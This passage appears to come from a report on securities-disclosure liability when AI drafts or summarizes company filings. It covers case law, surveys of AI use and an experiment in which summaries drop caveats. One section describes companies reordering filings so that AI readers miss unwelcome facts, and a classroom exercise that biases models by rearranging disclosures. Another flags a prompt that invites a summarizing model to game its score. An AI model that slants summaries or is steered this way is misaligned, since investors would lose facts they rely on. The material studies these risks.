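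Labaton's *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* raises the question of whether this would have excused Facebook, which paid $100 million to settle with the SEC. Labaton represents investors, so it has a stake in the answer. The quoted wording seems not to excuse Facebook, because Cambridge Analytica's purchase was specific to that company. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, wants the SEC's rules to establish that risk factors are forward-looking only. That would matter more, because companies could then argue that no reader should take "may" as a report on the past. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, answered that even for shared risks, investors most need to know how each company is exposed.

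These remain ideas. The SEC's proposal of November 13, 2026 deals with executive pay (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

### Opinions, buried facts and summaries

An editor can also soften a fact by turning it into an opinion. The leading case is *Omnicare* (2015), in which a pharmacy company wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead if it omits facts about the speaker's knowledge or inquiry that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. A company need not disclose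 every contrary view, such as one junior lawyer's doubts.

Filings often say "we believe", so a model asked for a paragraph on customers may well write "We believe our customer relationships remain strong". An investor would take that to mean that management holds this belief and has some basis for it. If nobody at the company had considered the question, the sentence would misrepresent management's views even if the relationships were strong. Comparing the draft with the company's customer data can't detect this, so someone has to ask who holds the belief and what evidence they looked at.

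A company can also disclose a fact in a place or manner that keeps readers from noticing it. Under the "buried facts" doctrine, which the Third Circuit described in *Werner v. Werner* (2001), disclosure is inadequate if a fact is hidden in a long document, or scattered in pieces so that a reasonable shareholder would not see what they add up to. Suppose a draft gives Norvane's 41% share on page 12, the June 30 expiry in a table on page 70 and the lack of a replacement on page 95. The draft would get a perfect completeness score, but few readers would put the three facts together.

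Facebook argued that the market had already learned about Cambridge Analytica from news articles. The district court found that most of the articles mentioned the data collection only in passing. To cancel out a misleading statement, the truth must reach the public with comparable "intensity and credibility". Investors still have difficulty arguing that a fact was buried in a document, because courts generally expect them to read it. The dissenting judge in Robinhood relied on that expectation.

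The problem of omission is most acute in the summary at the front of a prospectus, because a summary has to leave things out. The European Union's Prospectus Regulation of 2017 limits the standard summary to seven pages and 15 risk factors. In return, nobody is liable solely on the basis of the summary unless, read together with the rest of the prospectus, it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent, or omits key information that would help investors decide whether to invest. UK law has long had a similar rule.

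A summary can probably be deficient even when the full prospectus is complete. If "read together" meant that the body of the prospectus cures any gap in the summary, the "key information" condition would add almost nothing, because a fact missing from both would already make the whole prospectus defective. The United States has no comparable protection for the summary, which is part of the prospectus and subject to Section 11 like the rest.

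### Scienter when nobody noticed the gap

People drafted the filings in all of these cases, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so how the rules apply to a model's draft must be inferred from older law. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a short legal commentary, discusses whether a model can have the intent that a fraud claim requires, and then the more practical question of whether using a model to draft securities disclosures is itself reckless. It cites no case about a filing that a model drafted.

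If a company files a disclosure drafted by a model, a court would probably look for scienter in the people who approved the filing, not in the model. In *Janus* (2011) the Supreme Court held that under Rule 10b-5(b) the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to publish it. The Court compared a drafter to a speechwriter, because the person who delivers a speech controls its content. A company that files a model's text therefore makes the statements in it.

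If the finance chief knew about Norvane's notice and approved a draft without it, it makes little difference who or what wrote the draft. The case is harder if the notice stayed with the sales manager and the finance chief never heard of it. Many courts won't find intent by combining one employee's knowledge with another's signature when neither employee had that intent.

In March 2017 a Facebook spokesperson told a reporter that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. When investors sued, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claim over that statement because they had not adequately alleged scienter, but their claims over the company's risk factors survived.

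By one definition the district court quoted, people are deliberately reckless if they had reasonable grounds to believe that material facts were missing and failed to obtain them, although they could have done so "without extraordinary effort". Using a drafting tool hardly meets that definition by itself. A company might meet it, however, if it had tested its tool, found that it often missed customer letters, and then filed without making a ten-minute call to the sales department.

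A company that drafts with a model also has a plausible innocent explanation. At the start of a US fraud suit, the judge compares the inference that the defendants meant to deceive with the innocent alternatives, and the suit goes ahead only if the inference of deceit is at least as compelling. Facebook's lawyers suggested that the executives had not thought of mentioning Cambridge Analytica, which did not persuade the judge. A company could be more persuasive if it said that the software dropped the fact and nobody noticed, especially if it can show that its reviewers were honest and overworked. But many drafting tools keep a record of requests and versions. If the record contains Norvane's notice in one version and a request to make the text less alarming just before the next, investors will have better evidence of intent than they usually get.

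### Liability without intent

Under Section 11, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that it was careful. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuer's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Buyers must show that their shares came from the offering and that the registration statement was materially deficient. The company can defend itself by proving that a buyer already knew the missing fact, or that something else caused the loss.

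Suppose the software company sells five million shares at $20 in the spring, using draft B, which gives Norvane's share of revenue but not the notice. If the shares are worth $12 when the buyers sue, their damages start at $40 million. The company can reduce that figure by proving that something else caused some or all of the fall. An omission in the annual report can lead to the same result, because many listed companies use a short-form registration statement that incorporates their periodic reports. Text that a model drafted for the annual report in February can therefore become part of an offering in April.

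Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can raise a due diligence defense. For most of the text, they must prove that they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe that nothing material was missing. The standard is lower for parts prepared by a named expert, such as audited accounts. An AI model does not count as an expert because an expert must consent in writing to being named.

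*BarChris* (1968), a case about a builder of bowling alleys, is still the standard example of an inadequate investigation. The underwriters' lawyers had asked the managers sensible questions but accepted the answers without checking them against the company's contracts and minutes. The judge held that a reasonable investigation required some verification of those answers. Checking a model's draft only against the passages that retrieval software selected seems to have the same weakness. AI could also raise the standard for investigations. Once a bank can cheaply have a model search every customer contract for termination notices, it will be harder to call an investigation reasonable without that search.

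The chief executive and finance chief face a different test when they certify periodic reports. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report has no material misstatement or misleading omission, so an omission that neither of them knew about does not make that statement untrue. They also certify that they have designed disclosure controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated how well those controls work. For an AI draft, this second part is more demanding. The SEC's proposed half-yearly report would keep the certifications and the reporting on controls, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*.

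The SEC can enforce the rule on disclosure controls without proving fraud. It charged Unisys under that rule, according to the SEC announcement reprinted by the blogger Dissent (2024) in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. But the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed the disclosure-controls claims, Mondaq reports, because SolarWinds had a system for escalating incidents and the judge would not infer from mistakes in applying it that the system itself was deficient. By that reasoning, a drafting tool's omission of one fact would not show a violation, but a company with no procedure for getting customer notices to the people drafting its reports would be at greater risk of liability.

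### What changes if people still sign

Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets It Wrong* places liability on "the issuer and its counsel—not the algorithm", which is close to the common view that AI changes nothing because people sign the filing and answer for it. The paper is right about the issuer, but its claim about counsel is too broad for Section 11, which does not reach lawyers merely for helping to draft a registration statement, although they may face other claims.

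The reassurance is mostly accurate about who can be sued, but much less so about which suits succeed. The table assumes that draft B appears in the spring registration statement and that nobody who approved it noticed the missing notice.

| Rule | Who can use it | What they must show about fault | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors and the SEC | Scienter | No violation, unless the failure to check was reckless |
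| Section 17(a)(2) and (3) of the Securities Act | The SEC | Negligence | A violation if reasonable care would have caught the gap |
| Section 11, against the company | Buyers in the offering | Nothing | Liable, subject to the defenses on knowledge and causation |
| Section 11, against directors and underwriters | Buyers in the offering | Nothing; the defendants must prove due diligence | Depends on whether they checked the company's records |
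| Rule 13a-15 on disclosure controls | The SEC | Inadequate controls, with no need for intent | Depends on whether a working procedure existed |

If a person had deliberately cut the notice, every row would probably favor the investors or the SEC. When a model cuts it and no one notices, the fraud claim may disappear, but the company's liability under Section 11 stays the same. Outside an offering, investors might then have no remedy, leaving enforcement to the SEC, which is bringing fewer cases. Companies also have a perverse incentive to keep their executives from learning about a tool's failures, because scienter is harder to prove when executives know less. The rules on controls and due diligence counter this incentive only if someone enforces them.

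Using AI can also change who pays for a securities claim. Companies usually insure their directors and officers against such claims, but the National Law Review article warns that some policies now contain AI exclusions, and that even a narrow one could remove cover for an ordinary securities claim that rests on information AI supplied or refined. It also reports that insurers may start to require a senior executive to sign off on corporate statements as a condition of cover.

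Regulators have so far mostly applied their existing rules. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, reminded its members in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. FINRA's Rule 2210 on communications with the public prohibits brokers from omitting "any material fact or qualification" if the omission would make the communication misleading in context. The word "qualification" is especially relevant to AI summaries, which can keep a headline figure and drop its caveat. A broker who sends customers a model's summary of the software company's annual report must meet that standard, even if the report itself is complete.

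ESMA, the European securities regulator, told investment firms in 2024 that their management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Less guidance exists for company filings. Hamilton & Associates Law Group expects that future US guidance may cover how firms validate AI tools and whether they must disclose using them. Until then, the law firm advises companies to document each step of human review. That record would help directors show due diligence if the reviewers looked at more than the draft.

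## Surveys and field observation: how AI is used on disclosures today

How companies produce and check AI drafts affects whether anyone would notice a missing fact, but few companies describe this publicly. The most detailed evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates company reporting, commissioned Lancaster University to ask the people who prepare the reports about their use of AI.

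### The FRC study

The researchers interviewed 39 people: senior members of reporting and investor relations teams, plus advisers, software vendors and auditors. They also ran an online survey from February to April 2026, which drew 103 responses. They recruited respondents through a commercial research panel and by emailing the heads of investor relations at the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. The FRC and professional bodies also sent out requests. Thirty respondents worked at companies in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies in the FTSE 350, and 44 worked in the financial sector. People interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, so the survey may overstate how widely AI is used.

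In the survey published as the FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026), 39% of respondents said their organization had adopted generative AI for reporting, and another 31% said their organization was piloting it. Only these 70 people answered the questions about what they use it for.

| Use of generative AI | Share of the 70 users |
|---|---|
| Drafting narrative sections | 61% |
| Copyediting narrative | 57% |
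| Reporting trends and benchmarking | 56% |
| Checking consistency | 44% |
| Checking tone | 36% |
| Detecting errors and anomalies | 34% |
| Materiality assessments | 24% |

The 61% who draft with AI are about 43 people, or about 42% of everyone who took the survey. Even if the 70 respondents behind that percentage were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

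Only about 17 people reported using AI for materiality assessments, but this use matters more for omissions than drafting does. A drafting model can drop a fact that is already on the list for disclosure, whereas a model that assesses materiality helps decide what goes on the list. If it rates Norvane's letter as minor, a later check of the draft against the list won't reveal the omission. Some of the 17 may be doing something less risky, because the figures combine financial statements, narrative and sustainability reporting, and in sustainability reporting "materiality assessment" is also the name of a routine exercise for choosing topics. Another 40% of users planned to use AI for materiality assessments over the next 12 months.

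An FRC article, *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*, reports that 44% of companies require human review, although participants often called it essential. The other 56% may still read every draft without a formal rule, and reviewers at companies with a rule may look only at the draft. Asked what held companies back, 48% of respondents chose "very much" for output quality and hallucinations. The survey's list of 12 possible barriers did not include omissions.

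Senior staff reported AI drafting significantly less often than junior staff did. The FRC attributes this to first drafts being less visible to senior people, and warns that boards may not know how much their own companies use AI. That seems plausible. *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (Chiu, 2025) cites reports that many employees use AI even where the company has not officially adopted it, and 24% of the FRC's users said they also use public AI tools. But splitting 70 people by rank leaves small groups, and if the juniors and seniors worked at different companies, the gap may be weak evidence of what any particular boss knows. If the FRC is right, executives who certify disclosure controls have a problem, because they can't design a check for a step they don't know exists.

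The interviewees sounded more cautious than the survey respondents. They described using AI for basic first drafts, such as descriptions of charts and "roll-forwards", in which last year's text is the starting point for this year's. They did not use it for opinion or for management's account of performance, because they feared that even small errors would damage reputations and wanted the report to sound like management. Part of the difference probably comes from how people interpret "drafting". A junior accountant who has Microsoft's Copilot update a paragraph could tick "drafting" on the survey, while a finance director might reserve the word for writing management's discussion. The interviewees may also have been more cautious because they were talking to researchers hired by their regulator.

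Roll-forwards are not as safe as the interviewees seem to think, as Alphabet's "no material changes" statement showed. A draft rolled forward from last year's report can omit a customer who gave notice this January, because the old report has no paragraph about it.

Use of AI has probably spread fast. A year before the FRC's results, *Your Precocious Intern* (2025) concluded that generative AI had not reached report preparation "in any meaningful way". Falcon Windsor, a reporting adviser, and Insig AI, a technology company, published it after research with 40 FTSE companies. The comparison with the FRC's results is rough because the samples and questions differed.

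### What American executives and lawyers say

Much of the American evidence consists of executives' remarks. In January 2025 David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, said that AI could complete 95% of a Form S-1 in minutes. Confino (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO* that the job used to take six people two weeks. Solomon added that "the last 5% now matters because the rest is now a commodity". This second remark is more useful for understanding omissions, because 5% of a 200-page prospectus is ten pages and Norvane's notice takes up one sentence.

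Alan Denenberg, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, replied that AI provides "a good starting point but not much beyond that". In Davis Polk's *Alan Denenberg discusses with The Information why IPOs still need humans*, he objects to assembling a prospectus from competitors' disclosures instead of from management's own view of the company. Both men have a stake in the question, because Denenberg's firm sells the labor that Solomon's bank would save.

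In Cooley's *Should Companies Be Using AI to Draft Their Proxy?*, Broc Romanek, a lawyer at the firm, had AI write a sample paragraph about executive pay. It reported that a board committee had "approved an increase in CEO compensation reflecting strong company performance". Romanek's version of what a competent lawyer would write gives the size of the increase, 18%. It also ranks shareholder returns at the 65th percentile of similar companies, where the AI wrote only that they beat the median. The AI paragraph could be true and still leave out the figure that shareholders most want. But Romanek doesn't mention giving the model the 18% figure, so the example is better evidence of what happens when a model lacks the facts than of how well it drafts when it has them.

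Some companies have gone further than Denenberg would advise. In Maurer's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters* (Wall Street Journal, autumn 2025), Thad Trent, finance chief of the chipmaker ON Semiconductor, describes using AI for management's discussion. The company used to ask AI for one paragraph at a time. By 2025, Trent said, it was starting to have AI write whole sections, and the manager responsible for regulatory reports was editing them less and less. AI had also helped cut the time between closing the books and reporting results from ten days to roughly eight, and Trent was aiming for six.

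Less editing may mean that the drafts have improved or that the editor has come to trust them. In either case, editors mostly work on the sentences already in the draft, and a faster schedule leaves them less time to call the sales department.

Marie Myers, finance chief of Hewlett Packard Enterprise, made a stronger claim, telling Maurer that AI is "much better than humans" at picking up everything in the current earnings and making sure the report reflects it. That could well be true of the accounts, where the model can work through every line, but it doesn't extend to information the model hasn't been given, such as a letter nobody has uploaded.

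These two companies are not typical. In an informal poll at a Financial Executives International event in April 2025, 57% of attendees said they did not use generative AI to prepare external reports, 28% said they used it, and 16% said they used it extensively. Maurer notes that US companies have no specific duty to disclose whether they used AI to help write a filing.

### Looking for AI text in filings

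Researchers have therefore tried to find AI text with detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a passage. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* cites an estimate that AI wrote up to 4.5% of the new text in several types of company disclosure in 2024. The Decoder's *New study maps rapid rise of AI-driven writing across professional sectors* gives a figure of up to 24% for press releases of all kinds. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) mentions an informal analysis by Denain that found signs of AI in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls but few in SEC filings.

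These figures are lower than the FRC's 61% partly because they measure different things. A company that lets AI draft one paragraph counts as a user, even if people wrote nearly all of its text. The 4.5% estimate is also from 2024, and detectors often miss paraphrased text, so they can mistake a well-edited AI draft for human writing.

Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes the study that comes closest to addressing omissions. Giulia Redigolo of the Esade business school and Niccolò Marcarini analyzed more than five million sentences from US companies' risk factors between 2019 and 2024. They found 38% more AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. One would expect this pattern if a statement such as "Norvane accounts for 41% of our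 revenue" became "we depend on a limited number of customers".

The 38% rise is measured from an unreliable baseline. Few companies can have been drafting risk factors with AI before ChatGPT, so many of the earlier sentences counted as AI-generated were probably false positives. AI may also not be the cause of the vagueness. A company with nothing new to report may be more willing to use AI to draft its risk factors, in which case the vagueness would come from the company's lack of news.

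Irons (2025) took a similar approach to earnings calls in a dissertation, *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*. After the release of GPT-4 in early 2023, AI-like text became more common in executives' prepared remarks but not in their answers to questions. This makes the measure more believable, because executives answer live and can't easily have a model write their replies. The AI-like text was more positive and expressed less uncertainty. Omitted bad news or caveats could explain this, but the kind of softening in draft C could not, because it adds uncertainty.

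*More Than Human*, which covers earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, also found a more positive tone but reached a much more favorable conclusion. Managers with stronger incentives to mislead investors used less AI text, and analysts' forecasts were more accurate where companies used more of it.

| Study | Texts | Text with more AI | Market response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esade | Risk factors | Shorter, more readable, less specific to the company | Lower trading volume, weaker and slower price reactions |
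| Irons | Earnings calls | More positive, less uncertain, more forward-looking | Tone had a weaker link to returns |
| *More Than Human* | Earnings calls | More positive, more sophisticated | Larger reactions to earnings, smaller forecast errors |

The results for risk factors and calls may both be right. Delivery matters on a call, and a model can help an unclear speaker. *More Than Human* found larger benefits where the chief executive's style was less clear. Risk factors are useful mainly for their specific details, which generic prose tends to leave out.

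None of these studies measures omissions or errors, and a company that uses AI heavily may file better reports than one that doesn't. Detectors analyze only the text of the filing, so they can't identify a fact that a model dropped in an earlier draft. Tracing such an omission would require the company's records and drafts, which outsiders rarely see unless a lawsuit forces the company to hand them over.

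### How investors read filings with AI

Investors have been more open about their use of AI. In May 2026 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, surveyed 100 institutional investors that each manage at least $500 million. Its report, *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026), shows that 68% make moderate or extensive use of AI in their research, and 41% use it regularly on filings such as annual and quarterly reports.

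*How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) reports a survey of 100 investors. The most common use of AI on filings was extracting particular figures, at 60%, and 58% use it to summarize key sections such as management's discussion and risk factors. These percentages probably cover only investors who use AI on filings, because only 2% answered "none of the above", although 14% of those surveyed never use it on filings. If so, about half of the investors surveyed have AI summarize filings at least sometimes.

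Only 33% of respondents mostly or completely trust what their AI tools produce, and the Center describes the general attitude as "trust but verify". Their main worries are hallucinations, poor data and not knowing how the tool reached its conclusions. Checking each statement in a summary against the filing won't reveal what the summary omits, and reading the whole filing would undo the time saved. Still, 47% use AI to compare filings across periods and 48% to look for mismatches between the narrative and the accounts. Both uses could expose a fact that a company has played down.

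Less is known about individual investors. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites work by Ecker and colleagues showing that retail investors' overall trading moved with the recommendations of AI tools. Retail investors may depend on a summary more than a fund does, because a fund can pay for other sources.

### Writing for machine readers

If an AI model reads a filing first, the company may gain by writing for the model. Communications advisers use the term "AI engine optimization" for structuring text so that AI tools pick it up favorably, according to CommPRO. *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (Bloomberg Government, May 26, 2026) reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or downplay what executives don't want to highlight.

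Its best support is a classroom exercise at the University of Chicago, where Bradford Levy teaches students to process financial information with AI. One group tries to get a more favorable response from a model by rearranging a company's disclosure. The students may shuffle paragraphs or move a whole section to the front of the annual report, but they may not rewrite anything. Some models are less likely to use material in the middle of a document, a position effect that researchers have also measured elsewhere. Another group then tries to undo the bias.

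The exercise suggests that reordering can work on some models, but it doesn't show that companies do it. Deliberate reordering would be hard to prove in a real filing, because a dull passage in the middle of a long report looks the same whether or not someone put it there on purpose. Reordering also removes no facts, so a test of completeness wouldn't detect it. The buried facts doctrine might apply, but it's unclear whether courts would assume that a reasonable shareholder reads filings with a model.

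Levy thinks AI makes the SEC's campaign against long filings increasingly irrelevant. This view has some merit, because Justice Marshall assumed a reader who gets tired when he worried about an avalanche of trivial information. But if models miss information in the middle of a document, a long filing can still hide it.

There is less evidence from actual filings. Keren Bar-Hava, an accounting professor at the Hebrew University, studied 108 management's discussion and analysis sections (MD&As) from 27 large US companies between 2021 and 2024. *Is AI Coming for your MD&A?* (2025) reports that their tone grew steadily more positive even when results got worse. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), Bar-Hava argues that companies choose words that sentiment-scoring software won't flag. That may be true, but with 27 companies over four years it is hard to separate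 the influence of AI readers from other changes after the pandemic.

Companies can also respond to AI readers by publishing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* gives two reasons. Models sometimes invent facts, which somewhat protects a company that stays silent. Investors who allow for invented facts also trust real ones less, so companies gain less from disclosing. As this theory predicts, companies with more AI readers cut their voluntary disclosures after ChatGPT's launch.

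In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting*, Cao found a more encouraging drop in the kinds of misreporting that machines can detect. The two findings can both be true if companies behave better where machines are likely to catch them, but that would offer little reassurance about omissions.

### How much human-written filings leave out

Judging AI drafts fairly requires some idea of what people leave out. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) provide one measure by checking whether companies disclosed failures of AI systems. They matched 307 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, to 21 companies listed in the US. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

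| Closest match in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar matter | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Two of the four named incidents were expensive. Zillow took charges of roughly $304 million to wind down a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring its self-driving unit, Cruise. By contrast, the companies' filings included none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made errors. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read in full all the relevant filings for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed.

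An incident that no filing mentions is not necessarily material, as the authors repeatedly stress. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and a chatbot's mistake can embarrass Alphabet without changing the value of its shares. The database also draws on media reports, so many investors could already have known about the incidents. Companies disclosed only two of the 42 incidents that the authors rated severe, even counting disclosures of resulting legal matters, but the rating is based on harm to people, not to the company's finances.

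For 278 incidents, companies used only general language, like Facebook's warning that misuse of data "could" harm its business. The language matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 incidents. The authors did not judge whether any of the language was misleading, or whether a company had added it because of the incident.

The 1.3% is therefore a poor target for a drafting model. A test that counted every unnamed incident as an omission would fail almost all of these filings, including many that probably complied with the law. A fairer baseline would start with facts that experts had judged material and compare the disclosures that people and models drafted from the same records.

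Companies could also have used AI on the later filings, so the baseline may not be purely human. Chincholikar and Chawla found no trend in disclosure over the years, but they had only seven disclosed incidents and could easily have missed a trend.

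## Experiments on financial filings: summaries that change the reader's decision

Researchers can see what a model leaves out by asking it to summarize a filing and comparing the summary with the original. In June 2026, Lee and colleagues did this with quarterly reports and earnings calls from companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large US companies. They wanted to know whether someone who read only the summary would reach the same view of the stock as someone who read the full text.

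### How the experiment worked

The sources were 300 management's discussion sections from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, all from the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. A summarizing model received one complete source at a time and had to compress it into exactly 20 bullets, each with one fact or figure. The prompt included an instruction to keep the 20 most material facts if the source contained more than 20. Together, the bullets were about 4% of the source's length.

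Another model then played the investor. The researchers gave it either the full source or the bullets, told it to use no other information about the company, and asked what the text implied for the stock over the next quarter. It gave probabilities for three outcomes: "bear" for a loss of more than 5%, "bull" for a gain of more than 5%, and "neutral" for anything in between. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each took this role. Each read every text three times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

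The label with the highest probability counts as the decision. A decision flip occurs when the summary leads to a different decision from the full source, and the flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens. Because flips miss smaller changes of mind, Lee and colleagues also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities:

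distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

Suppose the full report leads the model to probabilities of 0.1 for bear, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for bull, and the summary leads it to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probabilities change by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8, so the distance is 0.4. The decision also changes from bull to neutral.

The two measures can diverge. If the summary had led to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the distance would be 0.2 and the decision would still be bull, although the model would be much less confident in it. If a model starts at 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, moving just 0.02 from bull to neutral flips its decision, and the flip rate counts that small shift the same as a complete reversal.

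Models also don't always give the same answer, so some decisions flip even without a summary. To measure how often, the researchers had the investor models reread the full sources. The decision flipped for 7.0% of management's discussions and 5.7% of calls, which gives a baseline for judging the summaries.

### How often the decision flipped

When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the summaries with the ordinary prompt, the decision flipped for 31.5% of management's discussions and 24.9% of calls. The average distance roughly tripled, from 0.050 to 0.153 for management's discussions and from 0.041 to 0.128 for calls.

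For management's discussions, the spread that Lee and colleagues report implies that the investor models' own inconsistency would flip about 3% of decisions for one model and 11% for the other. But the ordinary summaries flipped about 30% of decisions with either model, so inconsistency can't explain most of the flips.

The researchers also tried other ways of shortening the sources, all to between 4% and 5% of the original length:

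| Method | Flips, management's discussion | Flips, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| None (rereading the full source) | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Ordinary prompt, one chunk of the source at a time | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Deleting words that carry little information (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 59.7% |
| The same approach, adapted to long texts (LongLLMLingua) | 43.0% | 40.8% |
| Merging two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
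| Prompt asking for caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Auditing two models' summaries and choosing one | 19.5% | 19.9% |

The choice of summarizing model also affected the decision. When four models were given the ordinary prompt, summaries from any two of them led to the same decision only about 75% of the time on average. For a given company, some models' summaries pushed the decision toward bear and others toward bull.

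### The missing caveats

A flip rate doesn't show why decisions changed, since a wrong number in the summary could flip a decision as easily as a missing caveat. To look for the cause, Lee and colleagues had a model split each source into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a 12% rise in revenue. Context facts affect how to read a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a single order.

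Context facts made up 25% of the facts in management's discussions but only 9% of those in the summaries. A list of 20 bullets would therefore include about two context facts instead of five. Summaries of calls lost less context, which the researchers attributed to the transcripts being shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets.

The prompt may have caused part of this loss. It allowed only one fact per bullet, so a headline and its caveat took up two of the 20 bullets. A human editor working under that rule might well cut caveats too, and the experiment had no human summaries for comparison.

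The researchers then tested whether the missing context mattered. They took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added the dropped context facts at the end, and had the investor model read them again. For management's discussions, 37% of the flipped decisions reverted to the original. Some would have reverted anyway because the text was longer or because the model was reading it again, so the researchers also tried adding the same number of boilerplate facts or facts chosen at random from the filing. With these, only 16% to 19% reverted. The gap was narrower for calls, where 33% reverted with the dropped facts and 19% to 27% with the others.

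The add-back test is good evidence that lost context causes some flips, but 63% of the flips in management's discussions remained after the context was restored. Those summaries may have dropped important headline facts or overstated the ones they kept. The labeling also favored the result somewhat. The labeling prompt defined a context fact partly by whether the investor model would read a headline differently without it, so these facts were likely to recover more decisions than boilerplate. The random facts are a fairer comparison because the researchers did not choose them for having no effect.

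### Asking for caveats

The simplest remedy was a prompt instructing the summarizing model to keep the comparison that gives each number meaning, along with any caveats and offsetting evidence that would change its interpretation. Flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for management's discussions and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. The improvement for management's discussions is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 18 percentage points when Gemini was the investor. The improvement for calls could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers divided returns into five bands instead of three, with a flip rate of 30.7% under both the new prompt and the ordinary one.

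The new prompt changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one helped. It asked for caveats and let each bullet make one "point" instead of stating one fact, which leaves room for a number and its qualifier. It also told the summarizing model that another model would use the bullets to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment, and told it to preserve the source's "decision direction and confidence".

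That last instruction nearly tells the model to optimize for its score. A model could satisfy it by classifying a report as bullish and then selecting facts that make the reader bullish too. The summary would score well, but the reader would get the model's conclusion with less of the evidence needed to question it. A company or investor who adapts this prompt should probably keep the request for caveats and drop the request to preserve the decision.

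### Comparing two models' summaries

Lee and colleagues also built a more elaborate method called agentic context compression. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each summarize the source using the caveats prompt. An AI agent then looks for claims or omissions that differ between the two summaries and checks them against the relevant passages in the source, at least four times. It chooses the summary that overclaims less or, if they are about equal, the one that covers more of the material passages. The agent can't rewrite either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to make the decisions less faithful to the source.

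The method worked well on a Lockheed Martin earnings call. Management discussed Golden Dome, a planned US missile defense system, and described the opportunity as fluid and not yet quantifiable. It also warned that further problems could still appear on older programs, even though it had already taken charges on them. GPT-5.4 mini's summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek's summary kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it without seeing any investor model's judgment. Gemini's decision was neutral when it read the full call or DeepSeek's summary, but bull when it read GPT-5.4 mini's. That summary both dropped a warning and overstated an opportunity, so the example can't show which of the two changed the decision.

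Overall, the audit had the lowest flip rates in the table, but it was not clearly better than the caveats prompt alone, since the differences of 1.7 points for management's discussions and 2.2 for calls could be due to chance. For calls, the audit also cost about twice as much. It did better on calls than a random choice between the same two summaries, with flip rates of 18.5% against 22.2% when Gemini was the investor, so checking against the source seems to help.

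Longer summaries helped only partly. On a subset of 150 documents, with Gemini as the only investor, the researchers varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets. Longer summaries kept Gemini's probabilities closer to those from the full source, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the flip rate stayed well above the floor. If a model tends to select headline facts, it will use some of the extra bullets for more of them.

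### What a flip means

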